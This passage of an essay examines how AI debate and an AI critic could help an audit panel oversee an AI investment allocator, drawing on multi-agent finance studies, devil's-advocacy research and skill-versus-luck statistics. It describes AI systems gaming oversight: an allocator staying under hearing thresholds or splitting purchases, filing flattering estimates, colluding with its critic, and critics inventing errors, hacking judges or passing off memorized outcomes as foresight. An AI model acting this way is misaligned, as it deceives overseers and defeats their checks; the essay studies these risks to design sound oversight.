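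Debate reduced the largest losses. The price specialist's portfolio fell as much as 47.5% from its peak, while the worst falls for the three pairs were between 31.8% and 42.9%. Pei and colleagues write that the pairs offered no compensating improvement on this measure, but their figures show that the pairs had smaller worst falls than the specialist with the highest Sharpe ratio. A pension fund might accept a lower Sharpe ratio in exchange for smaller losses.

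The comparison also puts debate at a disadvantage, because nobody could have known in 2023 that the price specialist would do best. That specialist's ratio had a standard deviation of 0.22 over five runs, so its lead over the best pair could be due to chance. A pair beat the best specialist with two of the seven base models the researchers tried. Still, the full system, which scored 1.51, by default gives the separate specialists about nine times as much weight as the debated pairs.

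Huang and colleagues observed a worse result than averaging in one set-up, where four agents began with between 10% and 50% of their portfolios in cash. After five rounds of criticism and revision, all four held between 55% and 61%, more than any had proposed at the start. The researchers call this *sycophantic convergence*, in which agents give up their own positions to agree with the others. They also note that arguments for low-risk choices such as cash are very hard to fault, even though those choices don't have the highest expected return. An audit panel could create the same pressure. If it sends back every proposal in which the critic finds a weakness, the allocator's safest course is to propose very little, which also costs savers money.

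Preserving disagreement seemed to help. When two agents were converging too fast, the researchers made them revise again and limited changes to a portfolio to 10%. This raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 (p = 0.028), but with a third agent the gain shrank to 0.04 and was no longer significant. The researchers tried several interventions, so one result at this significance level could easily be luck. The agents could also have remembered which investments did well, in which case the limit would help by keeping them close to their first answers.

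Okawa shows that a shared bias can take over a group quickly. When their answers had little randomness, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that leaned slightly towards US stocks settled on a US-heavy portfolio within one or two rounds, and their returns fell. Okawa explains this with a model from physics. If the group's average opinion is *m*, on a scale from −1 to +1, its average in the next round is tanh(β(J*m* + h)), where J is how strongly the agents conform, h is their initial lean, β is larger when their answers are less random, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. If βJ is above 1, even a slight lean grows into near-agreement. With βh at 0.05, an undecided group ends up at about 0.88 when βJ is 1.5, but at only 0.10 when βJ is 0.5. In groups this small the threshold is gradual, and mixing different kinds of agents makes it more so.

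If an allocator's file shows that most of the 44 agents in Ang and colleagues' system favour a proposal, auditors should not treat that majority as dozens of independent opinions, especially if the agents run on the same model.

Huang and colleagues had a language model score each agent's logic, use of evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal claims. Over 210 runs, these scores had almost no correlation with the Sharpe ratio (0.07) or total return (0.03). More demanding instructions raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84 but did not reliably raise returns. This is the most awkward finding for an audit panel, because a panel that rules on the soundness of a case might be rewarding good writing.

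There are reasons not to go that far. Nearly all of the 210 runs scored close to 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so there were few bad arguments to compare with the good ones. Each return covered a single quarter. The agents also worked from public information about listed shares, which market prices already largely reflect, whereas an unlisted container terminal has no market price to reflect its weak lease. Above all, the scores measured whether an argument was well constructed, so a coherent case could score highly even if it rested on the kind of false premise that the critic in a hearing is there to find.

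### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Experiments with people come closer to testing whether a decision improves when somebody has to argue against it. In *devil's advocacy*, one person criticises a plan without offering another. In *dialectical inquiry*, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the decision makers consider both. Researchers compared these methods with consensus-seeking or with an "expert approach", in which decision makers receive an unchallenged recommendation. The expert approach resembles a board reading its allocator's memo.

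Charles Schwenk reviewed the laboratory studies in a meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). Devil's advocacy produced better decisions than the expert approach, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. This is mildly encouraging for a fund, because a critic can attack the allocator's proposal more easily than it can find a better investment.

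Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, found that both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their groups' decisions more readily and were more willing to keep working together. Whether a fund's auditors like the debates may therefore be a misleading guide to whether the debates work.

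Later research compared people told to disagree with people who really did. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers report that a sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than an appointed advocate. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey report that groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and that real disagreement among members counteracted this better than an appointed devil's advocate did. One plausible reason is that listeners discount an argument when they know the speaker would have made it anyway.

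The committee knows that MAIA has been assigned to present the case against investing. If a critic objects to every proposal, the committee can learn only from the content of its objections. A critic that is free to agree provides more information, because the committee can also learn from whether it objects. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of proposals are bad and that such a critic objects to 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 proposals, it would object to eight bad ones and nine good ones, so an objection alone would raise the chance that a proposal is bad from 10% to 47%.

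Nobody seems to have tested whether people respond to an AI critic that is free to agree the same way they respond to a sincere colleague. Human dissent is credible partly because the dissenter risks annoying the rest of the group, but an AI critic risks nothing unless the fund attaches some consequence to being wrong. The investor Warren Buffett has suggested such a consequence for human advisers, in which the fee of the adviser opposing a deal depends on the deal not going through.

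The older experiments also differ from an audit. Many participants were students working on business cases, and graders scored their recommendations without waiting for market outcomes. The groups that heard the criticism usually wrote the final plan themselves, so they could revise it in response to an objection. An audit panel can only approve a proposal or send it back, and it may have to decide while the allocator is still arguing, which the author of a written case does not do.

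## Choosing which decisions to hear and framing claims a panel can decide

Before a fund sends a decision to its audit panel, it has to choose the question the panel will answer. "Was this a good investment?" is the wrong question because auditors will look for the answer in how the investment did. For many years after a decision, returns are weak evidence of whether it was sound, and knowing them makes auditors worse at judging it.

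### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose an allocator beats its benchmark by μ a year on average, and its yearly excess returns have a standard deviation of σ. The ratio μ/σ is the *information ratio*, or IR. If one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t = μ / (σ/√T) = IR × √T

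The investment site Firstlinks calls this the key relationship for deciding whether a manager was just lucky. By convention, a record counts as evidence of skill once t reaches about 2, which a manager without skill would reach roughly once in 40 tries. Setting t to 2 gives T = (2/IR)². An allocator with an IR of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach that threshold, and one with an IR of 0.3 needs about 44.

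Even these figures are optimistic, because a skilled allocator has a 50% chance of reaching a t of 2 in that time. For an 80% chance, the expected t must be about 2.84, which takes 32 years at an IR of 0.5 and 90 years at 0.3. According to MoneyWeek's *Fund manager performance*, Lester Seigel and Ramasastry Ambarish estimated that it can take up to 175 years to tell skill from luck in equity markets.

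Norway's sovereign fund has one of the longest public records. *Returns*, published by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), gives an IR of 0.40 from 1998 to mid-2025. Over 27.5 years, that makes t about 2.1, which is just enough if each month's result is independent. But Døskeland and Sjuve found that good and bad months tended to cluster, with a correlation of 0.45 between one month and the next, so each month adds less new information than the formula assumes. After allowing for this, they calculated a p-value of 0.20, meaning that a manager without skill would produce an average at least this far from zero about one time in five.

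If each month depends only on the one before, a correlation of 0.45 multiplies the time needed by (1 + 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 2.6. At the IR of 0.42 that Døskeland and Sjuve report, the time needed grows from 23 years to about 60. This doesn't show that the fund's managers lack skill. They earned 402 billion kroner after costs, by Døskeland and Sjuve's figures, and the only statistical uncertainty is whether to expect more.

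The economist John Cochrane points out that measuring a fund's skill depends on that skill staying constant, which is a further problem for an AI allocator. If the fund replaces the allocator's language model every year or two, a 16-year record covers perhaps ten different systems, most of them no longer in use.

### Sound decisions that lose money

A single result is even weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of an allocator's decisions are unsound, that sound decisions beat the hurdle rate 60% of the time, and that unsound ones beat it 45% of the time. If an investment misses the hurdle rate, the chance that the decision was unsound rises from 10% to only 13%, because 40% of sound decisions miss it too.

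Auditors who know the result will probably draw a much stronger conclusion, because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Their verdict would also depend on when they looked. According to NBIM's figures, the Norwegian fund trailed its benchmark by 3.37 percentage points in 2008 and beat it by 4.13 points in 2009. The fund's renewable infrastructure returned only 5.1% in 2022 but beat its benchmark by 25 points, mostly because the benchmark, which consists of listed shares and bonds, fell. In 2024, renewable infrastructure trailed its benchmark by more than seven points.

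The 2008 losses led Norway's finance ministry to commission a review that handled hindsight well. In *Evaluation of Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund* (2009), Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer wrote that almost certainly nobody could have predicted the losses accurately. They asked instead whether anyone could have foreseen that such losses were possible. Using only pre-crisis data, they estimated how strongly the fund's active returns depended on *factors*, which are sources of return that many securities share, such as the reward for holding assets that are hard to sell. When they combined these estimates with the factors' actual returns in 2008, the model reproduced much of the loss. An owner who had known about the exposures, and how badly such factors can do, would not have been surprised by the losses.

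An audit panel can similarly ask whether a filing supports the decision and discloses how the decision could go wrong.

### A grid purchase and the claims inside it

That question is still too broad for one ruling. In an invented case larger than the container terminal, a sovereign fund's allocator proposes to pay $20 billion for electricity-grid concessions, contracts that give the holder the right to run power lines and charge for their use. The concessions will pay the fund $1 billion next year. The hurdle rate is 5.5% a year after inflation. The allocator assumes that the payments will grow by 1% a year after inflation through tariff indexation, a formula that adjusts the charges every year. The critic replies that the contracts do not guarantee this growth.

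Norway's fund made a purchase like this in 2025, when it invested in Germany's largest electricity transmission network, TenneT Germany (Tangen, 2026, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*). It was the fund's first investment in a power grid, and people made the decision.

Auditors who have never valued a grid can't say whether $20 billion is a good price. But the case contains several narrower claims, and the panel can handle each differently.

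| Claim in the grid case | Kind of claim | What the panel can do |
|---|---|---|
| The contracts guarantee 1% real growth | Fact or mandate limit | Read the clause |
| At the stated payments, growth and hurdle rate, the concessions are worth $20 billion | Calculation or model | Have a program rerun it, and hear argument about the inputs |
| The payments will grow by 1% a year in real terms | Forecast | Test the reasons now, and score a recorded probability later |
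| A public fund should own power grids | Value choice | Ask only whether the mandate allows it |

The wording of a claim determines how the panel can treat it. "The contracts guarantee 1% growth" is either true or false on the day of the hearing, whereas "We expect 1% growth" may be reasonable even if the contracts guarantee nothing. The ban on replacing filed claims stops the allocator from switching to the second claim once the critic finds the clause.

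### Facts and mandate limits

Factual claims need the least debate. For example, Norway's fund may hold at most 2% of its value in unlisted renewable infrastructure. Tangen told parliament in May 2026 that the fund had invested 0.4% and that its existing commitments would take it to 1% by 2030. Once the filing states whether it counts only money already invested or also money promised, anyone with the accounts can check whether a purchase would break the limit. A critic is useful here mainly for finding the relevant rule or document.

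Some limits apply to estimates rather than observable facts. According to NBIM's review of its strategy up to 2025, the fund's mandate also limits *expected relative volatility* to 1.25 percentage points. This is a measure of how far the fund's return is likely to stray from the benchmark's. Nobody can observe it, so a model has to estimate it, usually from past returns, and the estimate may be too low after a calm period. Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer give this as the probable reason why the fund exceeded an earlier version of the limit after 2007. The panel can check directly that the model's output is below 1.25, but whether the model estimates volatility well is a question about a calculation.

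### Calculations and models

Debate suits calculations because the two sides can trace a disagreement to a particular input or step. For example, Norway's fund had earned slightly more than its benchmark, and the 2009 reviewers asked how much of the difference came from common factors. If the fund could have earned the same return by buying those factors, it would not need to pay anyone to pick investments.

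Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer calculated the fund's monthly *active return*, which is its return minus the benchmark's, from January 1998 to September 2009. It averaged 0.02% a month, with a p-value of 0.56, so there was no statistical evidence of a gain. Ending the sample in December 2007, before the worst losses, raised the average to 0.03% and lowered the p-value to 0.01. Active decisions accounted for only 0.9% of the variance in the fund's total return, and the reviewers concluded that, to a first approximation, the fund was not actively managed.

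They then compared the active returns with ten factors. These included the difference in return between small and large companies, between cheap "value" shares and "growth" shares, and between safer and riskier bonds. They chose factors that researchers and investors already recognised, kept the list short, and as far as possible used factors that the fund could have traded on a large scale since 1998. A model of this kind has the form

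active return = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + ε

where each F is a factor's return in a given month, each β is the fund's exposure to that factor, α is the average return left over, and ε is the unexplained remainder for the month. The reviewers reported that factor exposures could explain about 70% of the fund's active returns.

Døskeland and Sjuve answered what sounds like the same question and got a very different number. Using seven factors for 1998 to 2024, they attributed only 0.05 of the 0.27 percentage points of yearly active return to factors, less than a fifth. Another 0.08 points covered costs, and the remaining 0.14 was α.

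The studies cover different periods and factors, and they may also use "explain" differently. In a regression, it usually means the share of the month-to-month variation that the factors account for. Døskeland and Sjuve instead divided up the average gain. A factor that rises and falls sharply but ends where it began can account for most of the variation and none of the average gain. Factors can also cancel out. In the later study, stock market exposure added about 0.06 points a year and exposure to another factor subtracted the same amount.

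If an allocator claims that its excess return is "mostly skill" and a critic answers that it is "70% factors", both could cite a respectable calculation, and the panel would have no way to choose between them. The panel should therefore send the claim back until it specifies what the share is a share of, which months it covers and which factors it uses. A program can then calculate the share, leaving the two sides to debate only whether a factor belongs on the list. Auditors can test that with the reviewers' own criterion, which is whether the owner could have bought the return without the allocator.

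### Forecasts

Debate can test the reasons for a forecast. If the allocator expects 1% growth because the contracts guarantee it, and the contracts don't, the panel can strike out that reason. But a regulator may still grant the growth, so the panel would be overreaching if it ruled that the 1% forecast is false or that growth will be 0.4%.

To test the forecast itself, the fund has to record a probability and compare it with what happens. A common measure is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the allocator gives a 90% chance that the regulator will approve next year's tariff rise in full, and the critic gives 60%. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.16 if it does, and 0.81 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, each system gets its lowest average score by stating the probability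 it actually believes.

Scores of this kind provide evidence faster than returns do. Suppose events that the allocator calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. The standard error of a proportion around 80% is 0.4/√n for n independent forecasts, so the shortfall reaches two standard errors after about 16 forecasts. An allocator could file that many in a year. The forecasts would not be fully independent, since one recession could make a dozen of them wrong, and an allocator that predicts next year's tariff decision well may not be good at predicting tariffs in 2050. The panel or the critic should also choose some of the events, so that the allocator cannot file only easy forecasts.

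Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer made two recommendations that fit this approach. They advised the fund to keep an internal record of its active decisions and group its strategies by how long their profits usually take to appear. For the slowest group, they wanted reports to emphasise measures other than returns, especially cash flow. In the grid case, the fund could compare each year's payments with those the allocator predicted, long before anyone knows the total return.

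A panel cannot settle some forecasts. The reviewers note that even 100 years of data leave a standard error of about two percentage points on the *equity premium*, the extra return from holding shares. If the allocator assumes 5% and the critic 4%, the data will not settle the disagreement within the panelists' lifetimes. The panel can still ask whether the purchase passes at both figures.

### Value choices and the limits of an audit

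A public fund's owners should decide whether it owns power grids and how much risk savers bear. Public auditors work under a similar restriction. A *performance audit* examines how well a public body does its work, rather than whether its accounts are correct. The *Performance Audit Principles* (2019) of INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, build such audits around economy, efficiency and effectiveness, that is, whether the body kept its costs down, made good use of what it spent and achieved its aims.

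Auditors at India's national audit office, the CAG of India, may examine whether the legislature or the government prepared and carried out decisions efficiently and effectively. They do not question the legislature's intentions and decisions, though they may look at whether faulty regulations or poor implementation kept a law from achieving its objectives. Under a rule like this, auditors could criticise officials for buying a grid without reading the contracts, but they could not criticise parliament's decision to acquire one.

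Other countries may draw the line elsewhere. ISSAI 3000 (INTOSAI, 2024) leaves the overall responsibility for auditing to each audit office's mandate. A fund that sets up an audit panel likewise has to write down which choices belong to the owners and are therefore closed to the panel.

Norway, for example, made such a choice. Døskeland and Sjuve could not show that the fund's active gains were statistically different from zero. The finance ministry still confirmed that the manager would continue within the existing framework, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026). An auditor may point out how uncertain the evidence is, but whether to continue despite that uncertainty is for the ministry and parliament to decide.

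The protection covers the owners' choices, not the allocator's. When challenged, an allocator has an incentive to present a doubtful assumption as policy, and even human managers can leave the purpose of a position unclear. For several years, the Norwegian fund held a smaller share of equities than its benchmark. Døskeland and Sjuve note that the fund's documents describe such positions both as active strategies and as risk management. They find the second description puzzling, because a fund with a long horizon and little need for cash is better placed to sell insurance against market falls than to buy it.

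A position with two purposes is hard to fault, because the allocator can call the smaller share a good bet if the market falls and prudent insurance if it rises. The panel can require the allocator to state one purpose in the filing, check that the mandate allows it, and apply the test for that purpose. It doesn't need to decide how much insurance the fund should have.

### Before or after the money is committed

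A hearing before the fund commits its money can prevent a loss, and nobody taking part knows how the purchase will turn out. But it delays the deal, and sellers may not wait. It also makes the auditors less independent later, because those who approved a purchase will find it awkward to criticise it two years on. A fund that holds hearings in advance therefore needs different people to review the results.

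A later hearing gives the auditors more time and leaves responsibility for the decision with the allocator, but the fund may be unable to reverse the decision by then. It can sell listed shares within days if the panel objects, whereas a $20 billion grid concession may take years to sell, probably at a discount. It therefore makes sense to hear large illiquid purchases in advance and most trades in listed securities afterwards.

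Hindsight is the main danger in a later hearing. A fund can reduce it by sealing the whole file on the day of the decision, including the allocator's claims and probabilities, and giving the panel that file without the results. The best time for the hearing is soon after the commitment, when there are hardly any results to hide. With older decisions, the two AI systems may have memorized the outcome, as they may in a backtest, even if the auditors don't know the outcome themselves. A critic could then present its knowledge of the outcome as foresight. The fund could reduce this risk by requiring the critic to support every objection with evidence from the sealed file or a public document that predates the decision, although the critic would still know where to look.

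### Which decisions to hear

An allocator may make thousands of decisions a year, and a panel can hear perhaps a few dozen. Decisions whose results become informative sooner have less need of a hearing. Døskeland and Sjuve contrast choosing between whole asset classes, a single bet lasting several years, with selecting individual securities, which involves many bets lasting months. If an allocator makes N independent bets a year of equal size and skill, its IR is √N times that of a single bet, and the time needed to detect skill is N times shorter. One bet a year with an IR of 0.1 would take 400 years to judge, but 100 such bets a year would take four. Much routine share trading can therefore be assessed statistically, so hearings should concentrate on large and infrequent decisions.

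Size is the simplest rule for choosing which decisions to hear, and funds already use it internally. At NBIM, investments above certain amounts go to the chief executive, who can't delegate them, according to a company document that Døskeland and Sjuve quote. An allocator could avoid such a rule by splitting a $20 billion purchase into five smaller ones, so the fund should add up related purchases before applying it. Novelty is another good reason for a hearing. When a fund buys its first power grid, neither the allocator nor the auditors have a record in grids to rely on.

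The fund can also let the critic request hearings. The critic reads every file, so a good one will find flaws that no rule about size would catch. But any flaw the critic misses will never reach the panel this way.

Choosing the investments that lost the most reintroduces hindsight. Cochrane notes that funds with short histories or volatile returns are more likely to show large gains by chance, and the same is true of large losses. A panel that heard only the worst performers would spend its time on new and volatile investments, whether or not the decisions behind them were sound.

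All of these rules leave gaps that an allocator could learn. Even if nobody trains it on the panel's rulings, its developers may adjust it until fewer of its proposals get sent back, and the allocator can achieve that by staying below the thresholds. A fund should therefore reserve some hearings for decisions picked at random after the allocator has closed the file. Because one AI system makes all the decisions, it may well repeat a mistake in many of them. If it uses an unsound assumption in 40 small purchases and the fund hears a random 5% of such purchases, the chance that at least one of the 40 reaches the panel is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

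The draw should include proposals the allocator turned down. Norway's mandate sets an upper limit on active risk but no target, and Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer observed that this makes it hard to fault the manager for taking too little risk. A panel that hears only purchases creates the same imbalance and adds to the pressure on the allocator to propose very little.

Only the random hearings allow the fund to estimate how often its allocator is wrong overall. The critic picks suspicious cases, so a high failure rate among them is weak evidence about the rest. The estimate takes time to narrow. If ten random hearings find no unsound decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten clean hearings in a row would happen about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 60 clean hearings, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that the panel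 recognises every unsound decision it hears. If it recognises only half, 60 clean hearings are compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

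## Choosing, equipping and rewarding the critic

The critic largely determines how many unsound decisions a panel recognises. It has to be better than the panel at spotting bad decisions, and it has to catch the mistakes of one particular allocator. Even a very capable model may miss those mistakes if it tends to make them itself.

### A copy of the allocator or a different model

A second copy of the allocator is the easiest critic to obtain, and it matches the allocator's skill exactly. But it will probably overlook much of what the allocator overlooked. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six AI models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. *When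 Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports similar leniency between models of the same family. It also finds that a checker from another family helps less the more its answers resemble those of the model it checks.

A critic that is a different model from the allocator is not always better at finding its errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in difficult mathematics. GPT-5 had more trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than with any other model's, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, marked nearly everything correct and could not identify stronger models' errors.

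The most capable models also seem to share many errors, whoever develops them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called *error consistency*:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5. The researchers refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to distinguish between different wrong answers. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The tests were multiple-choice, and the models are now old.

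Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one of these models is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). Using several such critics therefore adds little. The study estimates that n correlated judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4.

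Smaller *open-weight* models, which developers publish for anyone to run, made errors that were much less correlated with those of the leading models, at 0.07 on average. But they were right just 66% of the time, against 89% for the six leading models in the study. As a rough calculation, suppose these rates applied to 100 of a fund's investment decisions, 11 of them unsound. A leading model from another developer, at the study's average correlation of 0.42, would catch about six of the 11 and wrongly attack about six of the 89 sound decisions. An open-weight model would also catch about six, but it would wrongly attack about 29, so the panel would hear about five times as many false objections and gain little from the critic's independence.

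Other evidence suggests that leading models differ more than this. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three of them checked work against written requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Some models were strict and others permissive. Overlap and correlation are different measures, but the gap between the two studies is wide enough to suggest that how often models share errors depends heavily on the task. Neither study used investment files, so a fund would have to measure the overlap itself, on cases with known answers.

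Using two different models as critics may be better than choosing one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill and not from the difference between the models. A cheaper outside model did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. Song worked alone, and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, so the figures need independent confirmation.

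A reasonable starting point is therefore the strongest available model from another developer, with a copy of the allocator as a second critic if the budget allows. The fund should then keep whichever critic catches the most of this allocator's errors without raising too many false objections.

### Shared errors and collusion

The allocator and the critic could also cooperate against the panel. The critic might withhold criticism of the allocator, or both might steer the auditors towards a goal that neither has disclosed. Making the debate zero-sum discourages this, but less so when the same two systems debate every month, or when one developer supplies both and would be embarrassed by an exposed flaw.

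There is little evidence on how likely this is, partly because experiments with AI debaters have mostly looked at critics that attack too much. In the closest training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In one version, they told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. During training, the solver went back to solving problems correctly despite its instruction, because that won more often. The critic kept inventing errors, and the weakened AI judge accepted them. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since written instructions are easier to override than aims that a system has learned.

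The panel can't distinguish a critic that colludes with the allocator from one that misses its errors, because neither objects. Seeded cases can expose both, unless the colluding critic recognises the test. The fund can easily deny the two systems any shared memory or private channel, log everything they exchange, and occasionally replace the critic without informing the allocator. A critic from another developer is less likely to share the allocator's interests, even if it makes many of the same errors.

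### What the critic may see

The critic needs the same material as the allocator. If it reads only the allocator's memo, it can find contradictions in the memo and conflicts with public information, but not what the allocator left out. In the container terminal case, the memo could truthfully report that the tenant had renewed twice, and only the lease would show that the tenant doesn't have to renew again.

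| Record | Example of a flaw that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|
| Contracts and source data | A missing clause or an outdated traffic figure |
| The working valuation model | A formula that adds inflation twice |
| A log of earlier runs and discarded versions | The allocator filed the most flattering of many estimates |
| Past forecasts and their results | Repeated optimism about the same kind of asset |

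When equipping the critic, funds are most likely to forget the log of the allocator's earlier runs. Suppose the allocator estimates the return on the grid concessions 20 times under different assumptions, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If it files the highest estimate, the filed return will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The critic could check every number in the filing and find them all correctly calculated, yet miss this bias. Estimates from one model usually share most of their errors, so the real bias would be smaller, but nobody can judge its size without knowing how many estimates there were.

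The critic should be allowed to run the valuation model as well as read it. Kenton and colleagues' critic had no calculator and could not execute code, so it had to work through every step itself. A critic that can change one input and rerun the model is less likely to miscalculate, and it can give the panel a reproducible result.

One argument for withholding material from the critic is that reading the allocator's reasoning may lead it to think along the same lines. Song's data offer weak support at best. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 28.6% when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session and 27.1% when it did so in the original conversation. The difference was not significant, and the two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request. A fund worried about this can have the critic study the data and record an opinion before it opens the allocator's reasoning.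 This gives up less information than hiding the reasoning altogether.

Full access also narrows the choice of model. A fund may be unwilling or legally unable to send confidential contracts to a second AI company. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would probably raise more false objections. Whichever model it picks, the fund itself should copy the records to the critic, because an allocator that assembles the critic's file controls what the critic can find.

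### Always opposing or sometimes agreeing

Some funds may want a critic that opposes every proposal. The main argument is that failing to find a flaw does not prove there is none. A critic that is allowed to agree can stop looking early, and its agreement may reassure the panel more than it should. In one set of instructions, Kenton and colleagues applied this principle by telling a critic that found no error to direct the judge to the part most worth checking, rather than call the solution correct. Even when a proposal is sound, this helps auditors decide where to spend their limited time.

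A critic that must always object has to present weak objections as though they mattered, and the panel learns nothing from the fact that it objects, as with Mubadala's MAIA. In Elasky and colleagues' design, both sides could win, and the critic was free to agree, but it had to commit itself before the speeches began and could not switch afterwards.

Telling a critic to agree with correct solutions has little effect if the reward penalizes agreement. Kenton and colleagues gave some critics "Honest Broker" instructions, which told them to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. But the critics' reward was higher when the solution received fewer votes from judges. These critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. They ended up behaving like critics given the other set of instructions, pointing out real gaps but also quibbling over the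 wording of problems.

The critic can estimate the risk of a bad decision separately from arguing against it. Before the hearing, it records a probability that the decision is unsound, which the fund later scores. It then presents the best objection it can find, whatever that probability is. The panel sees both, so the critic can write "5% likely to be unsound, but check the tariff clause" without exaggerating the risk. No experiment described so far used this arrangement. The arrangement depends on the fund rewarding the critic for the accuracy of its probability, not for the probability's effect on the panel.

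### Rewarding upheld objections

A language model has no use for money, so a reward changes a critic's behaviour only if someone uses it to train the model, to choose between competing critics, or to pay the company that supplies one. In all three cases, the scoring rule determines what kind of critic the fund eventually gets.

Suppose an objection earns the critic 3 points if the panel upholds it and costs 1 point if the panel rejects it, while staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected score is

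3p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

which is positive whenever p is above 25%. More generally, with a gain of G and a loss of L, objecting pays when p exceeds L/(G + L). A threshold of 25% makes sense if letting a flaw through is three times as costly as hearing a needless objection.

But p is the chance that the panel agrees, and panels make mistakes. Suppose a panel upholds 70% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones. An objection that is valid with probability q then succeeds with probability 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.5q. This exceeds 25% when q is above 10%, so the critic gains by raising objections it believes are almost 90% likely to be invalid. If the panel upholds 30% of invalid objections, even a baseless objection earns 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2 points on average. The fund would have to raise the penalty to about 1.3 points to make baseless objections unprofitable.

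The critic can also influence that 30%. Rewarding it by the verdict invites judge hacking, because making an invalid objection more convincing earns as much reward as finding a valid one and may be easier. The fund should at least apply the penalty to each rejected objection. Otherwise, a critic could file ten weak objections and be rewarded for any the panel believed.

Later returns are a poor basis for scoring the critic, even though it can't influence them. In the earlier illustration, sound decisions beat the hurdle rate 60% of the time and unsound ones 45%. If the critic gains 3 points when an investment it opposed misses the hurdle and loses 1 when it doesn't, opposing a sound investment earns 0.6 points on average, so the critic does best by opposing everything. Equal stakes of 1 point give the right incentives, because opposing an unsound decision then earns 0.1 points on average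 and opposing a sound one loses 0.2. But each investment scores either +1 or −1, so it would take about 400 results to distinguish an average of 0.1 from zero at two standard errors. Purchases that the panel blocks also produce no return to score.

When an error is planted, the correct answer is known immediately, although the critic may learn to recognise planted errors. Planting also gives the critic a reason to keep searching when the allocator is good. If only two in 100 real proposals are unsound, a critic that always agrees will score almost as well as one that searches hard. Planting errors in one file in five makes the gap between their scores obvious.

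Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers. The critics learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the AI judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. For a fund, this favours scoring the critic mainly on the probability it records in seeded cases and giving the panel's verdict little or no weight.

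### Paying an adviser to oppose the deal

Company boards have a similar problem with investment bankers, who often earn their fee only if a takeover goes ahead. In his letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders for 2009, Warren Buffett suggested that directors who are considering paying for an acquisition with their company's own shares hire a second adviser, who is paid only if the deal fails.

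By the arithmetic above, the second adviser gains from a successful objection and loses nothing from a failed one, so it should oppose every deal, including good ones. Buffett wanted it to balance an adviser with the opposite incentive, and the directors still have to decide which is right. An allocator whose developers want its proposals approved is similarly biased toward approval, and a critic with the opposite reward could offset that bias. The panel would still need to be able to reject bad objections.

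Economists have studied when opposed interests lead to good decisions. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assume that each party can hide facts but cannot lie about them. A decision maker who knows what a party could reveal can then assume that whatever it withholds is unfavourable to it. If the allocator has the lease and will not show the renewal clause, the panel should assume that the clause hurts the allocator's case. The allocator therefore does best to show the clause unless it is the worst the panel could assume.

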